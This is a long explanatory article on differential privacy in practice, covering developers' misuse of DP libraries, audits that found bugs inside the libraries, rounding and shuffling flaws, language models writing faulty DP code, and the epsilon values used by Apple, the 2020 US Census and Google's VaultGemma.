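Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees. The chief executive earns 5 million, and the other 999 earn 50,000 on average and never more than 100,000. A developer looks up the highest salary, enters bounds of 0 and 5 million, and asks for the average at ε = 0.4. One person can move the average by up to 5,000, so the noise scale is 5,000/0.4 = 12,500. If the chief executive earned 100,000, the same procedure would set the upper bound at 100,000 and add noise with a scale of 250 to a true average of 50,050.

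The published figure lands more than 5,000 away from 50,050 in about 72% of runs with the real salary, but only about twice in a billion runs with the lower one. Anyone who sees a figure like 62,000 can therefore be practically certain that somebody at the firm earns far more than 100,000. An ε of 0.4 is supposed to mean that no result is more than 1.49 times as likely with one salary as with the other, but here the ratio is about 350 million.

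A bound is safe if the developer would have chosen the same one whatever the data contained, for example because it comes from a published pay scale. An upper bound of 100,000 treats the chief executive as earning 100,000, so the published average comes out almost 5,000 too low but has little noise. An upper bound of 5 million removes that bias but raises the noise scale back to 12,500. Many developers would want to look at the data before choosing, but they mustn't, because the bound would then depend on the data.

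The same mistake may be hidden in some of the eight OpenDP programs that counted as correct, since the developers had examined the dataset before they started and OpenDP can't check where its bounds came from.

### Warnings and hard errors

Diffprivlib's warning about missing bounds did little to help users. Two didn't notice it until a researcher pointed it out. Less experienced users misread it or played it down, and one said that the maximum "is probably a pretty decent bound to set". The maximum is a decent bound for accuracy, which may be why the mistake is tempting. A more experienced user found it a "weird message" from a library designed for privacy. Six people made mistakes but only five saw the warning, so at least one made a mistake that didn't trigger it.

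Users can't overlook a hard error in the same way, because they get no number to copy. But they may give up, and one OpenDP user said they would have done so by that point. Neither experiment tracked what people do after giving up. A developer who abandons a strict library might switch to an easier one or publish the figures with no protection, and then the hard error wouldn't have protected anyone.

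As a compromise, Song and colleagues propose that the software stop when the bounds are missing and offer to estimate them using part of the privacy budget. Users who switch this option on would then see a warning about lower accuracy. This seems better than either existing design, since a developer in a hurry would get a worse estimate but keep the privacy guarantee.

Better messages wouldn't help developers much with checking an answer afterwards. One OpenDP user "just kept hitting run" to see whether the results varied enough. With real data, twenty runs at ε = 0.4 use a total ε of 8, and averaging the twenty answers removes most of the noise. The variation also proves very little, because answers with far too little noise also vary between runs.

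Users weren't much better at catching faults in the library itself. None of the nine Diffprivlib users spotted the error in its function for averaging data with missing values until the researchers' code plotted many repeated answers side by side. Two then opened the source code, and one of them found the cause.

Users of every library had trouble with privacy budgets. In the study by Ngong and colleagues, 7 of the 24 participants couldn't correctly explain the total budget at the end of their hour-long session, even though the instructions had set it at 1.2. Some Diffprivlib and PipelineDP users didn't know whether the software was tracking it. Choosing the budget, ε, is a separate problem, but participants also disagreed about how much protection 1.2 gives, with opinions ranging from "very strong" to not nearly enough.

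### Do ease of use and correctness conflict?

A comparison of only Diffprivlib and OpenDP suggests a trade-off between ease of use and protection against misuse. Diffprivlib is quick, popular and easy to misuse, while OpenDP is slow, unpopular and hard to misuse. Song and colleagues describe an "inherent tension" between frictionless use and rigorous results.

Tumult Analytics is the main evidence against a simple trade-off between correctness and user satisfaction. Its six users finished most of the tasks, got every finished task right, and rated it second on both measures of satisfaction. It resembles Spark, a data-processing system that some of them already knew, and it requires the user to set the total budget and the budget for each query. PipelineDP doesn't fit the trade-off either, since its users made more mistakes than Tumult's and liked it less.

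In conference slides, Ngong and colleagues rate satisfaction with Tumult Analytics as "high", although the tool had more critics than fans. Song and colleagues point out that it handles only tabular data, while OpenDP and Diffprivlib handle more kinds of data. A narrower tool can check more of what its users do, so the design of Tumult Analytics may not carry over to tasks such as training a neural network.

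Still, much of OpenDP's difficulty had little to do with privacy. In the income experiment, the most common error came from mixing whole numbers with decimals, and one user asked why the library couldn't work out the type by itself. The Rust messages and confusing documentation didn't protect anyone either. But some experienced users welcomed the error about a missing dataset size, because the number of people in a dataset can itself be private. OpenDP could keep errors like that one and remove the obstacles that don't protect privacy. It had already begun to simplify its interface, but when Song and colleagues tested the newer version, nobody using it got past the first task.

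So the conflict is real for some design choices, especially whether to return a number when the bounds are missing, but it explains only part of the difference between these libraries. That conclusion depends heavily on six Tumult users doing three simple tasks. The next useful experiment would be to give Tumult Analytics to more people, with harder problems and no tutorial.

### What 2,021 GitHub issues show

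Experiments like these show little about what goes wrong in ordinary work. *Usability Issues in Differential Privacy Libraries* (Mahankali and Hallett, February 2026) covers 2,021 issues, which are bug reports and questions posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, from five libraries between January 2020 and March 2025. The researchers classified 637 of them (31.5%) as "API misuse", meaning that a developer had called a function wrongly or given it wrong values. Requests for example code were the next largest category, at 16.7%.

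The 31.5% misuse rate mostly reflects one library, and no single rate describes all five. PySyft, a general-purpose framework, supplied 1,387 of the issues, and 537 of those (38.7%) were misuse. In the other four libraries together, 100 of 634 issues (15.8%) were misuse. Weighting the libraries equally gives an average of about 25%, but that relies on Diffprivlib and Google's library, which had only 31 and 35 issues.

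The paper's misuse category also includes an example that looks more like a fault in the library than a mistake by the caller. A Google function returned its lower bound when a large dataset made an integer overflow. Mahankali and Hallett also acknowledge that maintainers open many issues themselves.

More importantly, people report only the problems they notice. Diffprivlib had 31 issues in five years and OpenDP had 469, but that isn't evidence that Diffprivlib is safer. OpenDP's errors interrupt people, who then complain, whereas a Diffprivlib user with an invalid average has no reason to report it. Issue counts are therefore better evidence of what annoys developers than of how often privacy fails. They also depend on the number of users and the maintainers' habits, so they can't show which library people misuse more.

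Mahankali and Hallett compare their figures with those from a 2019 study by Patnaik, Hallett and Rashid of questions about cryptographic libraries on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Misuse made up 14.2% of problems in that study, compared with 31.5% for differential privacy, or 15.8% without PySyft. Mahankali and Hallett attribute the difference to the complexity of differential privacy, but it almost disappears when PySyft is excluded. Stack Overflow and GitHub also attract different questions. Installation problems made up 22.1% of the cryptography questions and 0.2% of the GitHub issues, which may only mean that people take installation problems to Stack Overflow.

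A better reason to treat cryptography and differential privacy differently is that good settings for differential privacy can depend on the data. Mahankali and Hallett note that cryptographic libraries let developers choose from a limited set of well-understood options. The designer of such a library can therefore make it both simpler and safer by picking a good cipher and key length for everybody. A differential privacy library can't pick one upper limit on salaries that suits every dataset. Diffprivlib simplifies its interface by computing default bounds from the data, but this loses the privacy guarantee.

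Developers can write unsafe code that appears to work with either encryption or differential privacy. A message encrypted with a weak key still decrypts correctly, so Mahankali and Hallett overstate the contrast when they argue that encryption, unlike differential privacy, either works or visibly fails.

### Code written with language models

Many developers now ask a language model to write the program. In *DPCheatSheet*, Chu, Tian and colleagues (2025) asked six novices and three experts to use ChatGPT to write a program that finds products with above-average error rates without exposing individual users. None of the novices' programs met the privacy terms the novices themselves had stated. The experts also started from invalid code, but all three succeeded. They could recognise what was wrong and tell the model to fix it, while one novice simply asked it to "propose a solution using differential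 privacy".

The researchers then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was among the best at the time, to write five programs for each of three analyses. None of the 15 programs was private. Some used the wrong sensitivity, including one that set it to 1 when a single person could change the average by up to 7. Others took settings from the raw data, left part of the calculation without noise, or exceeded the privacy budget. One program used the whole budget of ε = 1.0 on each of seven products, for a total of 7.0. The fifth common mistake, adding far more noise than necessary, makes the answer inaccurate but doesn't break privacy. When the researchers described all five mistakes and asked the model to check its work, it fixed the five programs that computed averages but none of the ten harder ones.

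DPCheatSheet is a short course built around those mistakes, with a video of an expert correcting a model's code and five practice programs with one error each. In a test with 24 students, the 12 who took the course found 66.7% of the errors in two flawed programs, while the 12 who had a conventional introduction found 15.0%. Part of that gain must come from practice on the same five kinds of error that the test contained. The course also took 24 minutes, compared with 12 for the introduction.

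Even after the course, only 3 of the 12 participants noticed that the privacy budget had been exceeded. Several assumed that releases about seven different products could each use the full budget, because no event belonged to two products. But one customer could have used all seven, and that customer's privacy loss would add up across all the releases.

Five of the trained students came back at least three days later to write a differentially private analysis of their own choice with ChatGPT. They fixed 63.3% of the errors on average, and two of them produced a valid program. One student, whose results were too noisy, moved the noise to another part of the calculation. The new results looked steadier, but the program now exceeded its privacy budget.

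The models wrote all of this code from scratch, so it doesn't show how well they use libraries. A library like Tumult Analytics would have stopped the code from exceeding its privacy budget, but the developer would still have had to set sensible limits on the data. Chu and colleagues avoided libraries because few public projects use them, which makes it hard for a model to write code that runs. No published study seems to have tested how well newer coding agents, which write and run programs by themselves, use differential privacy libraries.

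The closest recent evidence comes from *DPrivBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which asked models whether a written algorithm had the privacy guarantee claimed for it, without letting them run code or use other tools. GPT-5, on its highest reasoning setting, answered 99.5% of 588 textbook questions correctly. On 125 questions from research papers, the newer GPT-5.5 scored 88%, where answering "no" every time would have scored 66%. These models are clearly much better than GPT-4o was at the kind of reasoning the novices got wrong.

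One of the questions they failed closely resembles the students' mistake about the seven products. A dataset is split into groups, and consecutive groups share no records. The question is whether the total privacy loss from a separate release about each group is no greater than the largest loss from any single release. It can be greater, because the first and third groups may share records. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly in one of five attempts, and the other leading models never did.

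Another apparent failure is less convincing, because the models that called the program private appear to have been right. The program leaves the last record out of a sum. Wang and colleagues say this doubles the sensitivity when someone adds or removes a record, but if the other records stay in order, removing any one record takes exactly one value out of the sum, so the sensitivity is unchanged.

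On the blog Ted is writing things, Desfontaines suggests, without much confidence, that coding agents may also have trouble because they rely on running a program to see whether a change worked. This catches many ordinary bugs but is "almost entirely useless" for privacy, he argues, because privacy faults rarely show up in the output. An agent that reruns a script is in much the same position as the OpenDP user who kept pressing run. To catch a privacy fault by experiment, a tester has to run the program many times on two carefully chosen neighbouring datasets and compare how often each result appears.

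## Audits that looked for errors inside the libraries

A caller who sets every bound and budget correctly still gets a false guarantee if the library's code is wrong. Testing the library from outside can reveal such errors. Suppose a tester runs a program 1,000 times with Ann's record in the data and 1,000 times without it, and guesses from each output whether her record was there. If the guess is "yes" in 900 of the runs with her record and 100 of the runs without it, some outputs are about nine times as likely with her record as without it. The real ε is at least ln 9 ≈ 2.2 by this estimate. Allowing for sampling error lowers that bound to about 2.0, so a stated ε of 1 is false.

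Google Research's *DP-Auditorium* (2024) packages tests of this kind, which need no access to the code. The tests take a lot of computation when every run trains a model. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) needed about 17 hours on a cluster with four graphics processors to collect a million observations from one small image classifier. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski showed in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* how to audit a single training run by adding or removing many records at once, but Annamalai and colleagues decided against such methods because the estimates weren't tight enough. Tests from outside the code also don't show developers which line is wrong when a library fails.

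### Record and replay

Cebere and colleagues look inside the program instead. A differentially private program usually consists of a few steps that add noise, joined by ordinary code. That code may compute a number from the private data and pass it to a noise step, as long as one person's data can't change that number by more than the declared sensitivity. Everything else, such as the amount of noise or the choice of which step comes next, has to be the same regardless of whose data is included.

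Their tool checks both rules by running the program twice. The first run uses a dataset D, and the tool records the input, declared sensitivity, noise settings and noisy output of every noise step. The second run uses a neighbouring dataset D′. At each noise step in this run, the tool records the new input but returns the noisy output saved from D instead of adding fresh noise.

The comparison works only if each noise step returns the same result in both runs. Otherwise, later code would legitimately behave differently, and the tool couldn't distinguish this from a leak. When the second run reuses the first run's results, any remaining difference must come from the private data. The tool then checks that the two inputs to each noise step differ by no more than the declared sensitivity, and that the same steps ran in the same order with the same settings. Developers can also mark other values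 that should never change.

The paper's example is a program that counts records, multiplies the count by 2 and adds Laplace noise at ε = 1, with a declared sensitivity of 1. The noise step receives 6 for a dataset of three records and 8 for a neighbouring dataset of four, so the true sensitivity is 2. The noise scale is sensitivity divided by ε, so the program uses a scale of 1 when it needs 2, which makes the real ε 2. An output can therefore be e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely with one person's record as without it, when the stated ε of 1 allows a ratio of only e ≈ 2.7.

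This assumes that the noise steps are correct. For a step that someone has written from scratch, the tool instead runs the step many times on the two recorded inputs, estimates its privacy loss from the results, and combines that estimate with the losses of the other steps. Testing a single step this way is much easier than testing a whole program, because a step often produces only one number.

### Four of the bugs

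The worst fault was in Synthcity, a library for making synthetic data (artificial tables that imitate the statistics of a real one). In its version of a method called PrivBayes, the noise scale is

2 × (number of columns − K) / (number of rows × ε),

where K is a setting for how many other columns each column may depend on. With ten columns, 1,000 rows, K = 2 and ε = 1, the scale is 0.016. With K = 10 it is zero at any ε, so the program releases the true values while still reporting a privacy guarantee.

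Diffprivlib's linear regression has what looks like a copying error. The calculation involves the squares of each input variable, so the sensitivity should be the square of whichever bound is further from zero. The code uses the lower bound twice and omits the upper one. If the values reaching this step lie between 18 and 65, the code computes 18² = 324 instead of 65² = 4,225, and the noise on that term is 13 times too small. If the lower bound is zero, the code adds no noise to that term. For values between −1 and 1 the sensitivity is correct, which may help explain why nobody noticed the error.

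The open-source engine from MOSTLY AI, a synthetic-data software company, can run two private calculations on the same column of numbers. One estimates the column's range, and the other finds values common enough to keep. When both run, for example on columns with few distinct values, each uses the full ε but the engine counts it only once, so a column with a reported ε of 1 has an actual ε of 2.

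Opacus, Meta's library for training neural networks privately, has a subtler fault. It calculates the expected batch size from the number of records in the dataset, but that number is itself private because the library's proof covers adding or removing a record. With 1,000 records in ten batches, the expected batch size is 100. Removing one record makes it 99.9, which the code rounds down to 99. Every training update then changes by about 1%, which the proof doesn't account for.

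These four bugs vary widely in severity. The one in Synthcity can remove the protection completely, whereas Cebere and colleagues say that the leak in Opacus shrinks as the dataset grows and matters only for small datasets. The record-and-replay check shows that a program has broken a rule, but it doesn't measure how much an attacker could learn. Cebere and colleagues acknowledge that, in theory, a step could depend on private data without changing the final output.

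### Are there really 13 violations?

The abstract reports 13 privacy violations in 12 libraries. The text of the paper describes these faults:

| Library | Fault | Number |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Cleans the data, then computes on the uncleaned version | 1 |
| SmartNoise SQL | Overstates how much privacy budget the user has spent | 1 |
| dpmm | Takes the range of possible values from the private data, in two algorithms | 2 |
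| Private-PGM | Understates a sensitivity that should be 4 | 1 |
| Synthcity | Can add zero noise; uses a private score to decide what to do next | 2 |
| Diffprivlib | Ignores the upper bound; takes the list of possible classes from the private data | 2 |
| MOSTLY AI | Counts a budget once but spends it twice; makes two decisions from raw data | 3 |
| Opacus | Uses the private size of the dataset | 1 |
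| JAX Privacy, Google, PipelineDP, OpenDP | None found | 0 |

These add up to 13 faults, but only 12 are privacy violations. The SmartNoise SQL fault is a logarithm missing from a formula, which makes the result far too large, so the software always falls back on a more cautious formula. Users run out of privacy budget sooner than they need to, but the data stay as safe as promised. The paper's summary table counts MOSTLY AI's two decisions as one fault, so it has 12 entries, or 11 without SmartNoise SQL. In a blog post about the paper, two of its authors, David Erb and Jack Fitzsimons, describe all 13 faults as previously unknown, but they also say that someone had reported the Opacus problem more than two years earlier and that it was still there.

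The correction hardly weakens the main finding that 7 of 12 fairly well-known libraries had at least one error that broke a stated guarantee. The paper gives the exact code version for each fault, so anyone can check it. But the paper doesn't give an error rate, because the auditors chose which libraries and algorithms to examine and say they stopped at the first bug in each algorithm (although they list two for Synthcity's PrivBayes).

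These numbers also aren't a sound basis for ranking the libraries. The auditors examined one clustering algorithm in Google's library and two synthetic-data algorithms in OpenDP. They didn't examine Tumult Analytics, which did well in the experiment with data practitioners, because their auditing tool can't yet handle software that runs across many machines.

A clean audit result doesn't rule out errors. Cebere and colleagues found no fault in Diffprivlib's histogram function, but Desfontaines, a co-author of the paper, criticized it on his blog, Ted is writing things. The function lets the caller give some records more weight than others and doesn't adjust the noise. A record with a weight of 3 changes a bar by 3, so its real ε is three times the stated one. Comparing two runs without weights would not reveal this.

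Cebere and colleagues also found that every library except Google's failed on some inputs containing infinite values or NaN, the marker programs use for "not a number". They report these failures separately from the 13. Programs normally enforce an upper bound by checking whether a value is larger than the bound. That check is always false for NaN, so the NaN gets through and can turn the final result into NaN as well. If NaN stands for a medical test that a patient hasn't had, anyone who sees a NaN result knows that at least one such patient is in the data.

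The audits took a few days in total, even though the auditors hadn't written the code. Several of the libraries' maintainers have since agreed to run the tests routinely, which is probably more valuable than the list of bugs. Private-PGM's error seems to have been introduced when somebody moved the algorithm into the package from its original research code, which had the right sensitivity, and a routine test could have caught it that day.

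### Rounding and overflow

The proof for the Laplace mechanism uses real numbers with infinitely many digits, but a computer stores a limited number of digits and rounds the rest. In 2012, Ilya Mironov showed that this rounding can destroy the guarantee even when the formulas are right. Noise added to 3 can produce some outputs that noise added to 4 never produces, so a single output may reveal which of the two was the true answer.

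Several libraries adopted defences, and in 2022 Haney, Desfontaines and colleagues bypassed them. Desfontaines explains how in *Tiny bits matter*. Computers store small numbers more finely than large ones. If the true answer is 1, the computer rounds the noisy result to a multiple of 2⁻⁵³ (about 0.0000000000000001), but if it is 0, the result can fall between those multiples. An attacker who sees a result between them knows for certain that the answer was 0.

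If the noise scale is 1 and the noise generator can produce every number the computer can store, about 27% of the results from a true answer of 0 would reveal that the answer was 0. A smaller ε makes such results less common, but each one is still conclusive.

The attack worked on Diffprivlib, OpenDP and SmartNoise Core, but it worked on the last two only if users had switched on an option that came with a warning. Desfontaines reported the problem to Diffprivlib's maintainers in November 2021, and the vulnerable code was still in the library more than three years later. The maintainers told him that they expected to add newer research "in due course".

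In *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries*, Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (2022) found a similar problem one step earlier, in the sum to which the library adds noise. A common type of whole number can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and a sum that passes this limit wraps around to −2,147,483,648 and continues from there. Suppose a company's payroll is 2,147,483,600 and it hires Ann at 50,000. The computed total jumps to about −2.1 billion. If salaries can't exceed 100,000, the library uses a sensitivity of 100,000, and at ε = 0.4 the noise scale is 250,000. That is far too little noise to hide the jump, so anyone who sees the negative total can tell that Ann is on the payroll.

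Decimal numbers don't wrap around as integers can, but rounding errors can build up over a long sum. In one example with about a billion entries, one person's data could change the total by 33 times the expected maximum. Merely reordering the data can have a similar effect. Mironov warned about rounding in sums in 2012, but Casacuberta and colleagues write that this part of his paper seems to have gone mostly unnoticed for a decade.

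"Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries and How to Fix It" found that essentially all differential privacy libraries added too little noise. One test attacked a library by trying to tell which of two datasets, differing in one person's data, it had used. The library's stated privacy parameter, ε, was 0.5, which should keep any attacker from guessing correctly more than about 62% of the time on average. The attack guessed wrong in only 3 of 20,000 runs.

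Casacuberta and colleagues chose the datasets to make the attack work, and real data would rarely look like that. The danger is greater when outsiders can send their own queries to a system, because they can write a query that transforms ordinary data into the required form. The risk is much lower for someone who publishes a single table. The researchers also proposed repairs, many of them small, and library maintainers made fixes in response.

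Rounding can undermine other kinds of mathematical guarantee too. Some programs are designed to prove that no small change to an image will alter a neural network's answer. In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that such a program could wrongly certify a network as robust because its proof did not account for rounding errors in the arithmetic. They developed a way to find images for which the certified claim was false.

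### Shuffled batches in private training

The most consequential mismatch may be in neural network training, where the noise and the privacy calculation can each be correct on their own but not match each other. The usual method, DP-SGD, trains a network on one small batch of records at a time. For each record, the program works out how the network should change and limits the size of that change. It then adds up the changes in the batch and adds noise to the total.

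The standard proof assumes that batches are chosen by Poisson sampling, in which the program decides at random, separately for each record, whether to include it in a batch. With 10,000 batches and a 1 in 10,000 chance of inclusion in each, Ann's record has a 37% chance of never being used in a whole pass, and it might be used twice. This uncertainty makes her record harder to detect, so the proof gives a smaller ε for the same noise.

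Most training software instead simply shuffles the records and splits them into equal batches, so Ann's record appears exactly once per pass. The other records can also help an attacker work out which batch she is in. Shuffling is faster, and the hardware works best with batches of equal size. The 2016 paper that introduced DP-SGD acknowledges shuffling in practice while assuming random sampling "for ease of analysis". Many later developers have shuffled their data but reported the ε for Poisson sampling.

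Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, calculated how large the error can be. For one pass of 10,000 batches, with noise at half the largest change a record can make and δ_DP at one in a million, Poisson sampling gives an ε below 1.96. Shuffling gives an ε above 10.99, almost the same as no shuffling. Ignoring δ_DP, an attacker who starts at 50-50 can reach at most 88% confidence under the reported Poisson figure, but the real figure for shuffling would allow 99.998%. The gap matters less with more noise. At 1.3 times the largest change, ε rises from under 0.031 to over 0.26, which is still good protection. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, also found substantial gaps over several passes.

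Annamalai and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit this. They trained a small network on pictures of clothes, in shuffled batches of 100 with a nominal ε of 1.0, and measured an ε of at least 3.46. With batches of 1,000 they measured 0.96, which is no sign of a violation. They also simulated the settings of published models. For one trained on photographs of places, the Poisson formula gives an ε of 7.53, but they measured 13.54. For another, the two figures were almost the same (6.24 and 6.39).

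Their attacker was very powerful. In the experiment with clothes, the attacker could watch every update during training and plant a false change in each batch. In the simulations, the attacker controlled all of them. Someone with only the finished network would probably learn much less. But differential privacy is supposed to hold against the strongest attacker, so a company that reports ε = 1 is claiming protection against that attacker, even if it doesn't expect to face one.

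Annamalai and colleagues found two kinds of faulty shuffling in 2.6% of public code repositories for ordinary, non-private training. In one, the program makes the batches first and then shuffles only the order of the batches. When the researchers used this method in private training with a nominal ε of 0.1, they measured an ε of 1.00.

When Chua and colleagues surveyed the libraries in 2024, most implementations used some form of shuffling. TensorFlow Privacy's function for calculating ε included a reminder that it assumed Poisson sampling, but users had to ensure that their sampling met this assumption. Opacus, unusually, offered Poisson sampling.

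Correct behaviour can look like a bug. In the PyTorch forum thread *Arbitrary batch sizes after passing dataloader through privacy engine*, Anirban_Nath asked why Opacus returned batches of 7 or 10 records after a request for 6. The reply was that private training needs Poisson sampling, which makes batch sizes vary. A developer who went back to equal batches to fix this would have invalidated the reported ε.

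The record-and-replay test would probably miss this mismatch, since it checks what goes into each noise step but normally doesn't check the formula that turns the steps into a total ε. The better remedy is to do the sampling the proof requires. Chua, Kumar and colleagues describe how to do this on large datasets by splitting the work among many machines, which leaves much less reason to shuffle instead.

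### Safer construction, proofs and tests

Cebere and colleagues advise developers to use libraries such as OpenDP and Tumult Analytics whenever they can, because these build programs only from approved parts and track sensitivity automatically. Following this advice would have prevented several of the bugs in the table. But an approved part can be wrong, as the rounding attack on OpenDP showed. These libraries are also the hardest for the new tool to test, because it needs to control the random numbers and can't do that for OpenDP's Rust code or Tumult's distributed calculations.

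Writing a proof for each component can also reveal errors. Casacuberta and colleagues discovered the faulty sums while writing proofs for OpenDP's components, which forced them to consider what the computer would actually do. A proof that treats the computer's numbers as exact would have missed both the faulty sums and the rounding attacks. Formal verification has the same weakness unless it covers the arithmetic as well as the algorithm. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it ran a particular program without revealing the data, but it doesn't show that the program uses the right sensitivity.

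Tests take less work than proofs and can be run on existing code. They can show that a guarantee is false, but not that it is true. Cebere and colleagues' tool checks only the pairs of datasets that someone thought to try, and only the parts of the program that those datasets reach. Rare random failures are even harder to catch. If a program leaks someone's record once in 10,000 runs, a tester who runs it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no leak.

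## Differential privacy in deployed products and public statistics

A company can run correct code, meet every condition in the proof and still promise the public more privacy than the guarantee supports. The protection depends largely on the value of ε and on what that ε covers, and announcements often omit both.

The earlier limits on an attacker who starts at 50-50 all come from one formula. A result can multiply the attacker's odds that Ann is in the data by at most e^ε, so their confidence can be at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). At ε = 1, this is 2.72/3.72, or 73%. Someone who made the same guess about many people, half of them in the data, would be right at most 73% of the time.

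| ε | e^ε | Highest confidence, starting from 50% | Highest confidence, starting from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 12.9% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 95.7% |

At ε = 0.1, an attacker can do only slightly better than a coin toss. At ε = 10, the guarantee allows even an attacker who began with a very weak suspicion to become nearly certain. These are upper limits, and a real attacker may learn much less.

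There is no agreed limit on ε. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) calls for a precise definition of a "small" ε, and warns that organisations may use the label "differential privacy" to imply a guarantee that a large ε doesn't provide. People who use the data have good reason to ask for a larger ε, because it reduces the noise. In the earlier salary example, raising ε from 0.4 to 10 would cut the noise scale from 250 to 10.

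### Apple's daily allowance

Apple announced in June 2016 that it would use differential privacy to collect data from iPhones and Macs, but it didn't disclose its choice of ε. Apple uses local differential privacy, in which each device adds noise before sending anything, so Apple never receives the true value. In the simplest version, a phone reports a yes-or-no value and flips it with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). The reported value is wrong 27% of the time at ε = 1, but only 1.8% of the time at ε = 4.

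Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) found Apple's ε values by decompiling the software, reading its settings files and changing the settings to see what happened (*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*). Each item a device sent had an ε of 1 or 2, which is normal in research. But the settings allowed two new words a day at ε = 2 each, plus ten links into apps, one emoji and one search hint at ε = 1 each, for a total ε of 16 a day. The links didn't work on Macs yet, so the real maximum there was 6 a day. On iPhones, which had slightly different settings, it was 14.

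The allowance renewed every day with no lifetime limit, and any unused part carried over. Someone who typed no emoji for 20 days and then used two in each of ten languages could have ten of them sent that day and the other ten the next. At 6 a day, the total ε reaches 2,190 after a year, and a bound of e^2190 gives no meaningful protection. An ε of 1 or 2 therefore held for each item, but it guaranteed almost nothing to a person who left the feature on.

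Tang and colleagues praised Apple for deploying differential privacy and asked it to publish its privacy parameters, which it later did for several features. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* gives an ε of 4 for most "donations" and 2 for those about health data types, with a limit of one or two donations a day. If the limits apply to each feature separately, someone who uses them all could reach a total ε of 38 a day. The emoji feature's daily ε rose from 1 in the system Tang and colleagues examined to 4.

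Even with published figures, the total is hard to be sure of. Desfontaines's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, which also draws on a technical paper from Apple, puts the figure for word suggestions at 16 a day, while the overview implies 8.

Apple promises in its differential privacy overview that it "can never associate the data it receives to any individual user". The noise is too weak to guarantee this at the epsilon values Apple uses, and Apple concedes that many observations from one user could in theory reveal that person's activity. Apple relies instead on attaching no identifiers to the data and storing no IP addresses. That may protect users well, but it requires them to trust Apple, which local differential privacy is supposed to make unnecessary.

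Apple's disclosure hasn't kept up with its newer products. In a post about Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, Apple promises "a mathematical guarantee that unique or rare prompts aren't discovered" when people generate custom emoji. Apple explains that hundreds of people must use the same term before it can discover the term, but gives neither ε nor the unit of privacy.

### The 2020 US Census

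The Census Bureau (2021) announced in June 2021 that it had chosen the privacy settings for its redistricting data, the population counts that states use to draw electoral maps. It said the system ensured that "the privacy of individuals is sufficiently protected" while keeping the statistics accurate. The Associated Press, in a story carried by WCNC, reported an ε of 19.61, much higher than in earlier versions that critics had called too inaccurate. The unit of privacy is a person in the dataset.

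Steven Ruggles, a demographer and one of those critics, now objected that the ε was too high to offer much privacy. "The inventors of differential privacy regard such a high epsilon as pointless," he said, as quoted in the Daily Herald's *Census releases guidelines for controversial privacy tool*. By the formula above, he has a point. Since e^19.61 is about 330 million, roughly the population of the United States, the bound would let an attacker go from one-in-330-million odds to even odds.

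The 19.61 makes the protection look weaker than it is, however. The bureau did its accounting with a different parameter, ρ, from a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy. Desfontaines lists ρ = 2.63 for the redistricting data. A common formula for converting ρ to ε is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ_DP)),

which gives 13.6 if δ_DP is 10⁻⁵ and 18.2 if it is 10⁻¹⁰. The noise is the same in both cases, so an ε of this kind means little without its δ_DP.

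The bureau's noise follows a bell curve, which allows a more useful calculation. Suppose an attacker knows everyone else's answers and is choosing between two equally likely records for Ann. The best possible strategy succeeds with probability Φ(√(ρ/2)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For ρ = 2.63 this is 87%, compared with the 99.9999997% that an ε of 19.61 would allow. The 87% is an average, and some draws of the noise would leave the attacker much more certain. The protection is still weak against an attacker this well informed, but few real attackers would know nearly as much.

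The redistricting data were the first of several releases from the same census, each with its own budget, so the public argument over 19.61 covered only part of what the bureau eventually released about each person. The largest budget on Desfontaines's list is for a file with detailed population characteristics, where ρ is 19.776 and the same calculation gives 99.9%.

### A privately trained language model

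In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe it in *VaultGemma* as "fully trained with differential privacy" and report an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ_DP of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), or a page or two of text. They used a form of Poisson sampling, which avoids the shuffling mismatch described in the previous section.

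This strongly protects a secret that occurs in only one sequence. Suppose a model that had never seen a certain home address would produce it by chance once in a billion attempts. Training on the one sequence that contains the address can raise that rate to at most about 7.5 in a billion.

The guarantee weakens quickly when text repeats. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times, though fewer than three for most sources. Each copy counts as a separate unit, so ε can reach 14 for seven copies together, which raises the permitted ratio from 7.4 to 1.2 million. An address that appears on fifty different web pages has no meaningful bound.

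The introduction to the VaultGemma report presents private training as a way to keep a model from being overly influenced by "any single document or user's data". VaultGemma's guarantee applies to individual sequences of text. It doesn't cover a long document as a whole, because the document fills several sequences, or all the data of a user who wrote many documents. The model's vocabulary of word pieces was also built without differential privacy. Sinha and colleagues disclose all of this in the technical sections, but someone who reads only the introduction may be misled.

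Differential privacy also made VaultGemma considerably less capable. It correctly answered 52% of the questions on a test of easy school science, compared with 71% for Google's non-private model of about the same size. Sinha and colleagues judged VaultGemma roughly as useful as non-private models from five years earlier.

### How much the numbers and units vary

The smallest ε on Desfontaines's list is 0.1, for a single Wikimedia release about editors in Russia. A LinkedIn system that lets marketers query data about people who engage with their content has a monthly total ε of 34.9, near the high end of the list. Two other deployments have an ε described only as "in the hundreds".

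Ranking organisations by these numbers would be a mistake. LinkedIn's figure covers one month of a user's data and a single analyst, so it could double if two analysts shared their answers. Google's pandemic mobility reports had an ε of 2.64 per user per day, which adds up to about 960 over a year. Desfontaines compares a system that protects each day of a user's data at ε = 0.2 with one that protects a whole month at ε = 3. The first protects any single day better, but its total over 30 days is 6, so the second protects the month better.

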